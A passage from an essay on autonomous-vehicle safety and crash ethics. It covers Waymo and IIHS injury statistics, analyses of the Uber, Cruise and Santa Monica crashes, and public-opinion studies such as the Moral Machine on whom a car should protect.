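Waymo has since driven far enough to count injuries directly. In July, *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) cited data to March covering more than 220 million driverless miles, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had. Waymo's page now covers 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026 and gives a reduction of 95 per cent. In September, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) noted that the company had also begun publishing the number of crashes avoided.

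Waymo vehicles were in about 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 predicted by the baseline for human drivers, so an estimated 55 were avoided. Under a Poisson model, a count of 3 is compatible with a true reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent, and even the low end of that range would be a large improvement.

Waymo's own researchers chose the human baseline. They used police records and mileage from the counties where the vehicles operate, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The baseline includes drunk and distracted drivers. For injuries of any severity, the researchers also raised the human figure, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. The adjustment is reasonable, but without it the 82 per cent reduction in injury crashes that Waymo reports would be about 74 per cent. The researchers didn't adjust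 the human figure for serious injuries, so the 95 per cent figure doesn't depend on this choice.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made an independent comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They read the descriptions in federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes would have led a reasonable person to call the police. They found that Waymo's driverless vehicles were in 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, the vehicles did slightly worse than human drivers, though the sample was small.

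The San Francisco figure differs greatly from Waymo's own figure of 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. Teoh and colleagues included crashes that damaged only property, and compared the vehicles with drivers across the whole urban area, where many streets are quieter than the ones Waymo serves. For injury crashes in all the cities together, the two studies found similar reductions of 81 and 82 per cent. There is strong evidence that Waymo's vehicles injure fewer people than human drivers do.

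The evidence is much weaker for deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports they studied, which covered about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). About 115 people die on American roads on an average day, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, or roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with that death rate would still have about a 50 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without a death. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

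### What a lower total leaves out

Waymo's figures also show which kinds of crash have become rarer. The table compares the number of crashes in which anyone was hurt with the number Waymo's baseline predicts for human drivers over the same distance.

| Injury crashes | Human baseline | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
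| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists make up about 20 per cent of the total for human drivers and 13 per cent for Waymo. Waymo's vehicles have therefore not become safer than human drivers at these people's expense, which should reassure anyone who feared that a company would protect its passengers by endangering cyclists.

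The comparison can't show whether Waymo divides the remaining risk fairly. That would take figures for other versions of its software, such as one with a wider passing distance, and nobody has published any. Front-to-rear crashes have fallen least and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that the vehicles had a 91 per cent lower rate of running into the car in front than human drivers, but only a 40 per cent lower rate of being hit from behind. Some of those crashes may happen because a cautious vehicle brakes when the driver behind doesn't expect it, in which case other people would bear some of the harm from its caution, but the totals can't show whether this happens.

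Crash counts also miss dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Waymo's vehicles had driven past school buses stopped with red lights flashing, and the company had recalled its software to correct this. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the regulator happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the correction. Waymo's recall filing mentions no collisions, so these incidents do not appear in the injury figures, although each may have put children at risk.

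The totals also cannot show what a vehicle would do if it had to hit one of two people. Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles are far too few to reveal a pattern, even if all three had involved such a choice. Investigators can learn more about how the software goes wrong from individual crashes, which they can examine second by second.

### Tempe, 2018

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the vehicle had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software first labelled her a vehicle, and later an unknown object and a cyclist, but never a pedestrian.

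Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and predicted her path again without it. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and could predict that a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It therefore never detected that she was walking across the road, although it tracked her until the crash.

The software recognised 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently. If full braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the vehicle would sound an alert and slow down gently. Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to step in, but she had been streaming a television show on her phone. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 kilometres per hour).

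The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. In the software, the failure began with perception and carried over into prediction. Uber's braking rules made it worse and, unlike the earlier failures, involved a choice of values. With the delay, Uber accepted more danger in a real emergency in return for fewer false alarms. The rule against braking hard only to soften a crash is difficult to defend on any of the views about crash ethics, and a planner that minimised expected harm would normally have braked.

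The vehicle could have slowed for the pedestrian without hitting anyone else, so there was no dilemma. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### San Francisco, 2023

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi in the next lane. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes and published the firm's findings.

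According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the robotaxi's software at first correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the car that hit her. The software could not have predicted that she would land in front of the robotaxi, which had slowed only slightly when it struck her.

The taxi's worst mistake was trying to pull over after it hit the woman, instead of staying where it was. She had fallen largely out of view of the lidar, and a wheel ran over her before the car stopped (Carrier Management, 2024). The software had lost track of her and misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision. When the taxi set off again, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.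 Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. It also failed to detect that the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb and did not need to move.

Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. But deciding whether to follow it here required an estimate of the chance that someone was under the car. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting in the lane for a remote operator to check has an expected harm of 0.002, and that dragging somebody has a harm score of 0.8. Pulling over is then worse than waiting if there is more than a 1 in 400 chance that a person is underneath. The chance was clearly higher than that, because a pedestrian had been directly in front of the car and then vanished, but the software pulled over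 as if the chance were zero.

The vehicle therefore failed mainly at perception. A better moral formula using the same estimate would not have helped, but a rule to stay still whenever a nearby person disappears from view might have. The Munich harm score would also have left out much of the injury, because it covers harm from the impact but not from what the vehicle does next.

### Santa Monica, 2026

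On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a queue of five vehicles in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road, passing in front of it and coming out from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

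Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that its vehicle detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to come into view, and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. At 6 miles per hour, the vehicle had less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it would have had at 14, so the difference could easily have spared her a serious injury.

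The comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, objects that the model begins when the child comes into view and so ignores whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. He adds that children stepping out between stopped cars are a normal part of school drop-off. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA similarly asks whether the vehicle was cautious enough, noting that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby.

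Some arithmetic supports Koopman. Under constant braking, the distance a vehicle needs to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. Slowing from 17 miles per hour to 6 takes 17² − 6², or 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 takes 225. A Waymo travelling at 15 miles per hour that braked just as hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before it reached her. The attentive human in the model travels further before braking, but would also have stopped in time if they had approached at 11 miles per hour.

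The speed limit where the vehicle hit her was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the vehicle was probably above the lower limit moments before the collision. That is possible, but the vehicle had just turned from a stop sign and may still have been accelerating, and the NTSB's account doesn't give its speed inside the zone.

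The NTSB has yet to determine the probable cause. On the published evidence, the vehicle's perception worked once the girl was visible. It may have lacked an estimate of how likely a hidden child was on that street at that time of day. If it did have a good estimate and still approached at 17 mph, the question is how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in the risk to a child, which is a question of values. A delay of a few seconds would have mattered very little because the car was empty.

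### How often real dilemmas occur

None of the vehicles in these three crashes had to choose which person to hit. The Cruise taxi came closest to having no good option, but its worst mistake was to move when it could have stayed still.

The reports on two serious Waymo crashes from 2026 do not describe a choice between victims. In Los Angeles, an SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and hit a Waymo that was slowing to let it pass, according to the federal crash report in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Miami Beach, according to The Machine Record, a Waymo had stopped for a car that then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the Waymo.

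A handful of crashes can't establish how often dilemmas occur, and the federal reports are a poor source for estimating this. They describe what the vehicle did and who was hurt, but to recognise a dilemma, an investigator would also need to know which other trajectories the planner considered and whom each would have endangered. Teoh and colleagues sorted 977 incidents by features such as crash type and whether the automated vehicle was mainly responsible, but not by whether that vehicle could have hit someone else instead.

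If a complete search of Waymo's 271.3 million miles found no trolley dilemmas, the Poisson formula would give an upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, of one in about 90 million miles. Waymo's vehicles drove roughly 50 million miles between April and June 2026, so at that pace there could still be two dilemmas a year.

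## Whom people want the car to protect

A rule requiring autonomous vehicles to minimise expected harm would be easier for a government to defend if most people already wanted it. Since 2015, researchers have asked the public what a car should do when it can't save everyone, and people usually answer that it should save the larger group. Their other answers change a lot with the wording of the question, and they often wouldn't buy the car they approve of.

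### A car for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, reports six surveys of nearly 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints the article with notes for students. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23 per cent approved. These answers fit the aim of minimising harm quite well.

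The same people were much less keen to own such a car. The researchers asked them to imagine riding with a family member and to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy each type. The median was 50 for a car that protected its occupants and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. PBS's *People want self-driving cars to value passenger safety over pedestrians, study says* focused on what people would buy. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reported that people thought a car ought to value occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put the occupants first.

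Bonnefon and his co-authors called this a social dilemma because buyers who each protect themselves leave everyone less safe, a point Gogoll and Müller also argued. But participants disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to save the greater number, and their median likelihood of buying an autonomous vehicle was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. If these vehicles are much safer than human drivers, a law that slowed their adoption could cause more deaths than it prevented in rare dilemmas.

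These ratings are weak evidence about real purchases. Nobody could buy an autonomous vehicle in 2015, and the researchers had just asked people to picture their own deaths. Californians now ride in driverless taxis every day without choosing an ethical setting, and probably without knowing whether there is one. This doesn't show that they would accept a car that might not protect them, because they may assume that it will.

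### Forty million decisions

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan then helped build the Moral Machine, a website that went online in 2016. Visitors saw drawings of a car that could not stop in time, and they chose between two outcomes. In one typical case, the car kills a child if it stays on course and a woman if it swerves. By the time the team published its results in *Nature* in 2018, the site had collected about 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

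The drawings varied nine features at once, including the number of characters, their age, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature changes the chance that people spare a character. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When one side was young and the other old, visitors spared the young about three times in four, a difference of 0.49 between the probabilities of sparing each side. They also favoured people who were crossing legally and people of high social status. They had weaker preferences for women, for fit people, for pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

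The researchers grouped 130 countries by how similarly their people answered and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains many countries in East Asia and some Islamic countries, and people there had a weaker preference for the young and a stronger one for the law-abiding. The Southern cluster contains Latin America and countries with French influence. People there favoured women and fit people more strongly and had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Hölzer notes that too few people in Africa took part for the researchers to find a separate African cluster.

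The participants were internet users who chose to take a viral moral quiz on the website, and most of those who gave their details were young, male and college-educated. Forty million answers make random error tiny, but they don't make the sample representative, so a national government can't treat the results as a poll of its citizens.

The results also give the expected-harm view only partial support. Visitors strongly preferred to save more lives, but they preferred to save the young almost as strongly, and a harm score that counts everyone's injuries equally can't reflect that second preference. A supporter of the view could count lost years of life instead of deaths, which would favour the young. No similar adjustment would justify favouring an executive over a homeless person. According to Hölzer, Bonnefon later explained that the team had included social status to show the limits of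 using such experiments to make policy.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not answer that the car should ignore a feature such as sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population, and asked about one feature at a time. One randomly chosen group had to pick a side, for example to kill men and save women or the reverse, while the other group could also choose to treat both equally.

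The first group's answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, and 87.7 per cent chose to save women over men. In the second group, 97.9 per cent chose to treat men and women equally. Nearly all the apparent preference for women therefore came from forcing people to choose.

Social status gave a similar result. Hölzer reports a comparison from Paulo and Kirchmair's book, in which 79.7 per cent of people saved the high-status person when forced to choose, but only 12.7 per cent did when they could choose equal treatment. The lower figure fits Bigman and Gray's second survey, in which 84.7 per cent of 843 Americans wanted the car to ignore status. Only the first survey included a forced choice, so the two figures seem to come from different samples, but the drop is much too large for a difference in samples to explain.

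In a third survey, Bigman and Gray gave 993 Americans a forced choice about which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9 per cent. This is good evidence that people don't want cars to consider personal features, but it can't show that they want cars to count lives, because both cars did so.

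### A disputed figure about numbers

The preference for saving more people matters most for minimising harm, but Paulo and Kirchmair disagree with Hölzer about how common Bigman and Gray found it to be. In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair write that when participants could choose equal treatment, 81.6 per cent still preferred to save as many lives as possible and 17.9 per cent chose equal treatment. Hölzer reads the supplement to Bigman and Gray's article as giving these figures the other way round. If Hölzer is right, the book loses much of its support for what Paulo and Kirchmair call perhaps their most important finding.

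The published article and the reply to it support Paulo and Kirchmair's reading. In the reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, the Moral Machine's researchers, wrote that equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many people over few. Bigman and Gray wrote that only the answers about lawfulness differed substantially between their first and second surveys. If four out of five people in the second survey had chosen equal treatment on numbers, those answers would have changed far more than the ones about lawfulness. The two readings swap the same pair of figures, so somebody has probably misread or mislabelled a column.

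Even the right figure would need careful interpretation, because "equal treatment" is ambiguous when the groups differ in size. People could choose it because they think the car should ignore how many people are on each side, or because they think every life should count equally, which is the usual reason for saving the larger group.

### Whether the word "kill" made the difference

Awad and colleagues accepted that the method affects the results but objected to the wording of the new third option, which mentioned only treating lives equally, while the other two mentioned killing. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less attractive.

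Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In their second survey, the third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. On half the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that equal treatment doesn't tell a car what to do. If it must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring their gender doesn't settle which one to hit. They therefore gave 102 people three ways to be impartial: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next. Each participant considered all three for each of three pairs of possible victims (a child and an elderly person, a man and a woman, and a doctor and a homeless person).

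The table shows how many people chose the impartial option as its wording became more specific.

| Impartial option | People offered it | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 1,223 | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide who dies without considering the feature | 843 | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 102 | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The three samples differ, and the last is small, so the exact sizes of the drops mean little. But the columns contrast sharply. People want the car to ignore gender however researchers describe the alternative, while their support for ignoring age seems to depend on not having to think about the child who dies as a result.

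Awad and colleagues also let visitors to the Moral Machine set a slider for each of the nine features, including age, after 13 dilemmas. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, most positions still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. The most common position for gender, fitness and status was the midpoint. Status was the only feature on which the slider positions clearly contradicted the earlier choices.

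Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's own answers, which may have kept people's final settings close to that estimate. The researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at sliders that people had moved, but someone can move a slider and still stop close to where it began. The 2025 survey also found a preference for saving children, so the preference is probably real, at least among these participants.

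### What an impartial car would do

Of the three impartial rules that Paulo and colleagues tested, people liked staying on course best. They chose it 76 per cent of the time when it was offered, compared with 67 per cent for a random choice and 61 per cent for alternation. This gives some support to Hölzer's case for braking in lane. But each dilemma was a choice between one life and another, so the study did not test whether people would choose these rules over saving more lives.

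The rules can give terrible results when applied alone. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill both a mother and her child unless it swerves. Swerving left kills only the child, and swerving right kills only the mother. Staying on course is impartial, but it kills one more person than necessary. Paulo and colleagues suggest first excluding that option and then choosing at random between the other two.

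Some people seem willing to let chance decide whom the car saves. *Equal Chances or Fewer Victims?* (Matros, Bilen and Matros, 2026) reports three experiments in which people supported giving passengers and pedestrians equal chances of survival. This preference persisted when the researchers reworded the question and offered other odds. Equal chances conflict with minimising harm whenever the groups differ in size. If a car had to kill either one passenger or five pedestrians, deciding by a fair coin toss would result in three expected deaths, while always saving the pedestrians would result in one.

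Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, also found that people do not always want the car to endanger the smaller number. They showed 406 people crashes in which a car could either continue into pedestrians or swerve and endanger its passengers, with one or three people on each side. Participants could also state no preference, and did so in 18.9 per cent of cases. With three pedestrians and one passenger, they wanted the car to swerve 71 per cent of the time. With one pedestrian and three passengers, they still wanted it to swerve 55 per cent of the time, and to continue only 27 per cent.

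The number of people at risk affected the answers, as Tolmeijer and colleagues emphasise, but more than half still put one pedestrian ahead of three passengers. Those answers would contradict minimising harm if swerving were certain to kill all three passengers, but participants may have expected the car's body and airbags to save them, which could make swerving the option with less expected harm. A survey that leaves the severity of injuries open can't distinguish this explanation from a preference for protecting pedestrians even at greater expected harm.

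Bigman and Gray suggest that a car can value lives equally in practice by ignoring features such as gender and age, or failing to detect them. But Hölzer points out that a car can treat groups unequally without identifying them. Children are smaller and therefore harder for sensors to detect, and a system trained on few images of a group may recognise its members less reliably. To find and correct such differences, developers have to label people by characteristics such as size or skin tone during testing, even if the car ignores those characteristics on the road.

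### Small risks instead of certain deaths

The surveys so far mostly concern unavoidable crashes. Krügel and Uhl asked about ordinary driving instead. In December 2021, they showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of an autonomous car travelling between two other road users. The sample was representative of the population by age, gender and region. Each person saw one of 29 versions and could move the car left or right in 99 small steps.

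Participants learned that a collision was very unlikely but became more likely as the car got closer to either side. The middle position gave the lowest total chance of a collision. Krügel and Uhl also told them that any collision would kill everyone involved and that the car could not hit both sides.

As a simplified example, suppose an empty autonomous car drives between a car with five occupants and a car with one. All figures are invented and given per million trips.

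| Position | Collisions with the car of five | Collisions with the car of one | All collisions | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Closer to the car of one | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

A planner that only avoided collisions would stay in the middle, while one that minimised expected deaths would move towards the lone driver, doubling that driver's risk.

On average, participants left the car almost exactly in the middle when the cars on either side each had one occupant. When one had more occupants than the other, they moved away from the fuller car, and moved further as the difference grew. On a scale where 50 is the middle and higher numbers are further from the fuller car, the fitted line gives a position of about 61 for an empty autonomous car with five people on one side and one on the other.

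This is stronger support for minimising expected harm than most of the trolley surveys provide, because participants accepted more collisions to reduce expected deaths. But it only supports the direction in which they moved the car, not how far they moved it. The best position depends on how steeply the risk rises as the gap shrinks, and participants saw this only as red bars under the cars. The results are also averages, so some participants may have moved the car a long way while many others left it near the middle.

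The lone driver might reasonably object to this result, because they would face a higher risk only for travelling alone. On the fair-distribution view, somebody would have to justify that higher risk to them. Krügel and Uhl's participants judged the scene from above or from inside the autonomous car, but not from the lone driver's position.

### When people imagine themselves inside

Some participants imagined being the passenger in the autonomous car. For them, moving the car away from the middle raised their own risk of death, from 2 to 2.5 in a million in the example above. They still moved it, and Krügel and Uhl found no significant difference between them and the people who positioned an empty car.

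The researchers checked that passengers had understood the risk they were taking. They invited some participants back and asked where a collision was least likely, and 99 out of 108 correctly chose the middle.

Krügel and Uhl conclude that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, and so the social dilemma from 2016 may be milder on real roads. They compare taking such a risk to rescuing a child from a burning building, which more people would attempt if they had a chance of surviving. This is plausible, but the two studies used different questions. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, while Bonnefon and his co-authors found selfish answers mainly when they asked which car people would buy. Their participants also gave unselfish answers about what a car should do. Testing the explanation would require asking people whether they would buy a car that took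 small risks for others' benefit.

It is also unclear how vividly people imagine themselves in a picture. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no effect of perspective either. Their participants preferred swerving 63 per cent of the time as passengers and 64 per cent as pedestrians. In an earlier virtual reality study, people who saw the crash as pedestrians gave more self-protective answers, and Tolmeijer and colleagues suspect that still images engage people less. Krügel and Uhl propose a better test in which participants would lose real money whenever their own car crashed.

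The rule that every collision was fatal also limits the study. It let the researchers compare the probability of a crash with the number of victims, but it removed differences in how badly each person would be hurt. In some versions, a cyclist replaced the car on the right. When the car on the left had one occupant, people gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference could have been due to chance. On a real road, a cyclist is far more likely than a driver to be seriously hurt, and participants might have given the cyclist much more room if the instructions had allowed for that difference. The study therefore can't show how people would weigh a likely bruise against an unlikely death, a comparison that a planner with a harm score makes all the time.

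### Whether designers should follow public opinion

Paulo and Kirchmair want regulators to use such preferences, but not on their own. They start from a method that the philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Researchers first collect people's judgements and try to remove the effects of bias and poor survey design. They then compare what is left with moral theories that philosophers take seriously. A policy has more support the better it fits both. When the result is unclear, Paulo and Kirchmair use human rights as a tie-breaker.

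Surveys and moral theories disagree about whether the car should consider age. Visitors to the Moral Machine preferred to save the young, but most people in Bigman and Gray's second survey wanted the car to ignore age. A utilitarian might save younger people because they have more years of life ahead, while Kant's ethics forbids choosing between people by their personal features. According to Hölzer, Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that the car should ignore age because human rights law includes a right to equality and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination.

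The conclusion is reasonable, but the method as described uses the right to equality only to break ties. If 95 per cent of the public wanted cars to save the young, and most moral theories could be made to agree, that right would never be considered. Someone who thinks it matters should let it exclude a policy, however popular the policy is. Hölzer partly reads the proposal this way when he says that human rights act as a gatekeeper.

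Hölzer also objects that the method doesn't specify how much weight to give public opinion against moral theory. He thinks human rights may add little to theories that already forbid discrimination, and may rule out some policies without determining which of the rest to choose. He also asks whether manufacturers would need different software for each culture. Basing those versions on the Moral Machine's clusters would be awkward, since a car can cross a border mid-journey.

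The number of victims is a harder case than age. In most surveys, people prefer to save the larger group, which utilitarianism also supports. But Germany's ethics commission could not agree on whether victims may be offset against one another, even though it had a constitutional court ruling on human dignity to draw on. The tie-breaker is therefore least clear on the number of victims, the question that matters most for minimising harm.

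Krügel and Uhl give a different reason to use public judgements. They suggest that imposing a risk on people may be acceptable if they have agreed to it, and that training a car on the judgements of a representative sample could count as a kind of collective agreement. People would give these judgements calmly, before anyone knew who would be in danger, and the car would then follow them in situations where a human driver would act selfishly. This is an attractive feature of autonomous vehicles, but an average of many people's answers isn't an agreement. A cyclist who wanted the car to keep further away has not consented to the average position just because it includes their answer.

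The deeper objection is that a survey can show what people think is right, but not whether they are justified in thinking it. Inferring the second from the first is what philosophers call the is-ought fallacy. Goodall told Scientific American that some of the Moral Machine's results were unethical, such as putting dogs ahead of criminals. Bigman and Gray argue that if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed racial bias, and nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. Edmond Awad, the Moral Machine's lead author, told Inside Science that experts don't have to cater to public preferences they find problematic.

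Paulo and Kirchmair can answer that their method doesn't make this inference, because moral theory and human rights both check opinion. That is a fair reply, but it gives opinion a smaller role than the words "why your opinion matters" in the book's subtitle might suggest. If moral theory or human rights can override public opinion whenever it is wrong, opinion mainly helps to choose among policies that are already acceptable.

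That role is still worth having, and people may fill it better when they have to give reasons. For the master's thesis *Ethical autonomous vehicles*, Saarinen (2024) interviewed five people and held a group discussion to look for a consensus. The participants strongly opposed choosing victims by age. They also preferred a predictable car that confined harm to whoever had caused the danger, and by default to its own user, over one that minimised total harm. Five people can't represent the public, but the result suggests that the popularity of saving the greater number may depend partly on how quickly people have to answer.

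Tolmeijer and colleagues think society will never agree on one right way to crash, and recommend asking which behaviour people find unacceptable. The surveys are most consistent on this question, with large majorities rejecting cars that consider gender or status. They are much less useful for setting the numbers engineers need. Krügel and Uhl came closest to asking about these numbers, but didn't ask how high a cyclist's chance of injury would have to be before the car should brake towards a pedestrian instead of swerving.

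## What moral judgement weighs besides outcomes

Most of those surveys asked whom a car should hit, but people also judge driving that hurts nobody. They would think badly of someone who sped past a school even if no child was hurt, and worse of someone who did it to frighten the children than of someone who had missed the speed limit sign. Expected harm can explain part of this, because speeding past a school is dangerous. But an expected-harm planner scores only the danger, so it would rate both drivers the same.

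### Agent, deed and consequence

In 2014, Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed the Agent-Deed-Consequence model of moral judgement. According to the model, people combine evaluations of the character and intentions of whoever acted (the agent), whether the act kept or broke a rule (the deed), and how things turned out (the consequence). These parts match virtue ethics (which focuses on character), deontology and consequentialism, respectively.

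It is easy to judge a kind driver who obeys the rules and arrives safely. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, in which a drug dealer carrying illegal goods drives a bleeding child carefully to hospital and the child dies. A planner that minimised expected harm would account only for the child's chances of survival and the danger to others on the way.

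### How people rated ordinary driving

Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, tested the model on everyday driving. Their first study surveyed 457 ethicists recruited through a bioethics journal's mailing list. Each ethicist judged two short stories. In one, a parent is driving a child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. The parent is either caring or abusive, and either stops or speeds up. The child then either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other, a man taking a cat to the vet either obeys or ignores a stop sign.

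The researchers varied character, rule-keeping and outcome separately to measure how much each changed the ratings. The scale ran from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). About half the ethicists read the stories and the rest watched them as computer animations. The table shows how much higher the average rating was when each feature was good rather than bad.

| Feature | Text | Video | All ethicists | Effect size (all) |
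|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's character | 1.06 | 3.72 | 2.39 | 1.21 |
| Rule-keeping | −1.37 | 1.66 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| No collision | 1.97 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 0.53 |

The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference in ratings divided by their spread. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Character had a large effect overall and was the only feature that clearly raised the ratings in both formats. Whether the car crashed made no measurable difference to the ratings of ethicists who watched the videos. Ethicists who read the stories rated drivers who broke the rules more highly than drivers who kept them.

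In the second study, 146 students without training in moral philosophy each watched 15 clips on a 360-degree screen. The clips covered five situations, including one in which a driver has to give way to an ambulance on a narrow mountain road. Good character raised the students' personal ratings by 3.27 points (an effect size of 1.16), about four times as much as rule-keeping, which raised them by 0.88 (0.31), or a good outcome, which raised them by 0.73 (0.26).

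The result for written stories is hard to reconcile with the 2025 study, in which Pflanzer and colleagues gave 274 philosophers almost the same texts. Keeping the rules raised the philosophers' ratings by 2.73 points, the largest of the three effects. The gap between that and −1.37 is far too big to be chance, so a difference in the wording, the samples or the analysis probably explains it. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that some readers may have seen passing a stop sign as a breach of convention rather than a moral wrong.

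The effect of character may also be smaller than it looks. The stories introduced the bad drivers by showing them being cruel to a child or a stray dog, and participants rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was, all things considered. A low rating could therefore have reflected the cruelty rather than the driving. The researchers acknowledge that such strong cues may have exaggerated the effect, and recommend subtler ones, such as differences in driving style.

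Both studies of professionals also used a questionnaire to sort participants by whether they cared most about motives, duties or welfare. The groups did not differ measurably in how they weighed the three features. This is encouraging for efforts to write widely acceptable rules for vehicles, though people who agree about yellow lights and minor collisions may still disagree about swerving into a cyclist.

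These studies are also a limited guide to planning because their stories described what actually happened, whereas a planner has only probabilities. If two drivers run the same red light at the same speed and only one hits a pedestrian, people tend to blame that driver more, which philosophers call moral luck. The outcome effect in these studies is therefore partly a response to luck, so a designer can't use it to determine how much weight people would give to expected harm.

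### What character could mean for software

The drivers in these stories were human. Software has no feelings towards a child or a dog, but Cecchini and colleagues argue that a vehicle's goals and driving style can work like intentions and character. They suggest designing vehicles to show good character in how they accelerate and brake, and in their courtesy at junctions. A vehicle that creeps towards people on a crossing may seem aggressive even if it never touches them.

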